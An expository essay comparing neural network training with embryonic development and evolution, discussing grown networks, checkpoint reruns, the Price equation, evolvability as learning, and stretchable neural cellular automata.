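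Generators selected for performance at only the youngest or oldest age generally failed at other ages. Those selected at three ages often worked at the ages in between, even though their wiring changed substantially. The experiment tests whether a generator's behavior can persist as it grows. Because the researchers fixed in advance when and where each neuron appeared, it doesn't test whether growth can organize itself.

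In ordinary training, a half-trained network can be useless without affecting the finished one, so it is a mistake to assume that an intermediate stage serves its own purpose, as a larva's form does.

Zhou (2026) makes a stronger claim for growth in *Structure as Computation*. Zhou simulated development from one stem cell, using rules inferred from gene activity in mice. The simulation produced 5,000 cells, 85 of which matured into neurons. A network containing the circuit these neurons formed reached 92% accuracy on handwritten digits after one pass through the data.

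This is poor evidence that growth produced a useful circuit. Training adjusted about 67,000 weights leading into and out of the circuit, and signals could also bypass it. Removing the circuit would leave an ordinary network with 85 hidden units, which can learn to recognize digits by itself. Zhou reports that a randomly connected circuit did not learn as quickly, but gives no accuracy figures for it after training. The reported 200,400 connections also far exceed the 7,225 one-way links possible among 85 neurons, even counting links from a neuron to itself.

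### Rerunning a history

An embryologist cannot return an embryo to an earlier day and let it develop again. Genetically identical animals are the nearest substitute, and they still develop differently. A researcher who has saved a network's parameters, optimizer state and data order can restart training from that point, either unchanged or with one change.

Saphra's essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* shows what biologists have to do instead. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with individual markings that help it recognize the eggs of the cuckoo finch, a parasite that lays in other birds' nests. Naturalists first took the markings for camouflage. The evidence that they aid recognition includes comparisons between continents where such parasites have been present for different lengths of time, and cases of birds that spread to islands without parasites and whose eggs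 gradually lost their markings.

Researchers can run the equivalent experiment on a network directly. When Chen and colleagues suppressed attention between grammatical partners throughout training, BERT's jump in grammar did not occur, and when they encouraged it instead, grammar improved earlier. A comparison of 25 finished BERT models that differed in their seeds did not reveal this dependence, because the attention had no significant correlation with grammar scores.

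This difference raises the standard of evidence for claims about networks. A biologist may have to rely on natural experiments, but someone who trains small models can usually test a claim about how those models developed. Outsiders can seldom run such tests on the largest models, which leaves them worse off than an embryologist who can experiment on many eggs.

### Training as evolution

Saphra prefers to compare training with evolution. Besides vestigial parts, the essay in The Gradient discusses how one structure may depend on another, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing. Structures may also compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on vision. Some may be useless side effects.

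Switching off part of a finished network cannot always distinguish these cases. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a model becomes worse at French without a certain neuron, the neuron might just interact strongly with the rest of the model. Removing even a vestigial part can do harm if it has become entangled with other parts.

In one of Saphra's projects, text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. The researchers suspected that runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss landscape, but the runs in one cluster might simply have been learning more slowly. Checkpoints showed that models near the center of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

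All these arguments apply equally well to embryology, since a hand, for example, depends on an earlier limb bud. Showing that evolution is the better analogy would require a closer match between gradient descent and natural selection.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a mathematical one. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the Price equation gives

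change in average trait = variance of trait × slope of fitness

Suppose a trait has values of 1, 2 and 3 in equal thirds of a population, with relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. After selection, the average rises by 0.33, from 2 to 2.33. This increase equals the trait's variance, 2/3, multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, 0.5. Gradient descent has a similar form, with the learning rate in place of the variance.

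Frank extends this to a general formula that also covers Newton's method and Adam, and describes it as a way of dividing up change rather than an empirical hypothesis. Evolution and training can therefore be written in the same notation, but this is not evidence that they behave alike.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's formula classifies algorithms without showing which of them could faithfully simulate evolution. Grimmer treats a network's parameters as the average genotype of a small group within a large asexual population, and the learning rate as the variance within that group. For the simulation to be faithful, the group's average must also drift at random. For one parameter, to a first approximation,

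variance of drift = variance from mutation − change in the group's variance

If mutation contributes 0.1 and the group's variance shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, the drift must have a variance of 0.2. With a constant learning rate, the group's variance does not change, so the drift's variance equals mutation's contribution. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent with this noise is a valid simulation of asexual evolution. The same is true of Adam after a small change to its momentum, the part of each step carried over from earlier steps.

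This answers the objection that a single training run has no population, but only for runs with the added noise. Ordinary minibatch noise comes from sampling the data and may not have the required form. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) also stresses that evolution alters its own sources of variation, selection and inheritance. A standard optimizer follows the same rule throughout a run, apart from scheduled changes in settings such as the learning rate.

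### Evolution as learning

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) reverse the comparison, arguing that learning theory may explain how natural selection, which acts only on present advantages, can make future adaptation easier. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) gives the example of limbs. A single change can help if limb lengths vary together, but if each varies independently, a taller body requires several changes, and an animal with only some of them may be worse off.

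Connections between genes can produce such correlations. According to *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016), selection on the strength of these connections is formally equivalent to certain learning rules for neural networks. An evolving population could therefore overfit, becoming good at producing forms that succeeded in the past but poor at producing new ones.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated the evolution of gene networks that developed insect-like forms, each with its own combination of antennae, forewings, hindwings and tail. The environment switched among three target forms from a family of eight, and the researchers then checked whether the evolved networks could produce the other five.

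In learning theory, adding noise to the training data and penalizing strong or numerous connections are ways to prevent overfitting. The evolutionary counterparts, noisy environments and a penalty on connections between genes, made development more likely to produce the unseen forms. How fast the environment switched also mattered, much as a learning rate does. In this case the analogy led to predictions that could have failed, but they were more likely to succeed because the simulated gene networks have the same mathematical form as neural networks.

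Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, treats regulatory connections as parameters, past selection as the source of training data, and new environments as the test. In machine learning, error on new data often rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls again in much larger models. Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation should likewise generalize better, so yeast should cope with new conditions better than bacteria. Frank also predicts that older regulatory circuits should generalize better than recent ones.

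The article presents no new data on these predictions. A fair test would have to account for other differences between yeast and bacteria, such as population size. Frank's argument relies partly on simple solutions occupying larger regions of parameter space. This part may suit evolution better than training, because the size of a region should matter more to random mutation than to gradient descent.

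Living systems may also adapt without selection. *Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) describes networks of interactions whose connections give way slightly under stress. Occasional disturbances then reorganize the network in a way equivalent to associative learning. If living systems do this, they can adapt without a population or an explicit loss function, and the boundary between evolution and learning becomes less clear.

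### One process or three

In an animal, evolution changes the genome, development builds the body, and learning changes the brain. Ordinary training uses one rule to change one set of parameters, so it combines work that biology divides. Systems that grow restore some of the divisions:

| System | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of development | Counterpart of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Training | No separate process | The same training |
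| Neural cellular automaton | Training of the cells' shared rule | Cells form a picture by applying the rule | None in the standard version |
| Simulated animals of Fehrman and colleagues | Search for a wiring generator | Neurons appear on a fixed schedule and the generator connects them | None |
| Self-assembling networks from 2024 | Search for a growth program | The network assembles itself | Activity and experience reshape the network |

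Ordinary training, like the growth of an embryo, forms parts that were not there at the start. But no compact rule builds each new network from scratch, so training has no counterpart to a small mutation that alters a whole body by changing how it grows.

Erden and Faltings (2025) make a related criticism in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*. They compare machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory of evolution that combined selection with genetics but largely left out development. They attribute networks' poorly organized internal structure, and the loss of old knowledge during new training, to the same omission. The loss of old knowledge is well supported, since the language models that Constantinescu and colleagues trained forgot almost all of their first language. The criticism of internal structure is overstated, because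 induction heads are organized, reusable structures that form without any developmental program.

Hartl and colleagues show what a separate growth rule makes possible. In 1917 the biologist D'Arcy Thompson showed that stretching a grid drawn over one species of fish could turn its outline into that of another. Hartl and colleagues looked for changes in a cellular automaton's rule that would stretch the picture it grows. The rule had about 12,400 parameters, but an adjustment described by only 320 numbers could control the picture's width, and another of the same size could control its height. The researchers scaled each adjustment by the logarithm of the desired stretch d:

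new weights = old weights + constant × log(d) × adjustment

Doubling and halving the width require equal and opposite changes. The researchers trained both adjustments only on a blue fish, but the adjustments also resized a lizard and a fire extinguisher and largely preserved their internal features.

The adjustments transferred because all these automata shared a set of base weights. Hartl and colleagues don't expect them to work on automata trained independently, whose weights would probably be incompatible. The technique comes from the fine-tuning of language models, so a compact change can also have broad effects in systems that don't grow. In the automaton, however, the change alters a rule, and the cells then build the whole picture again. Early attempts to find a similar adjustment that would let automata regenerate did not produce one that worked generally.
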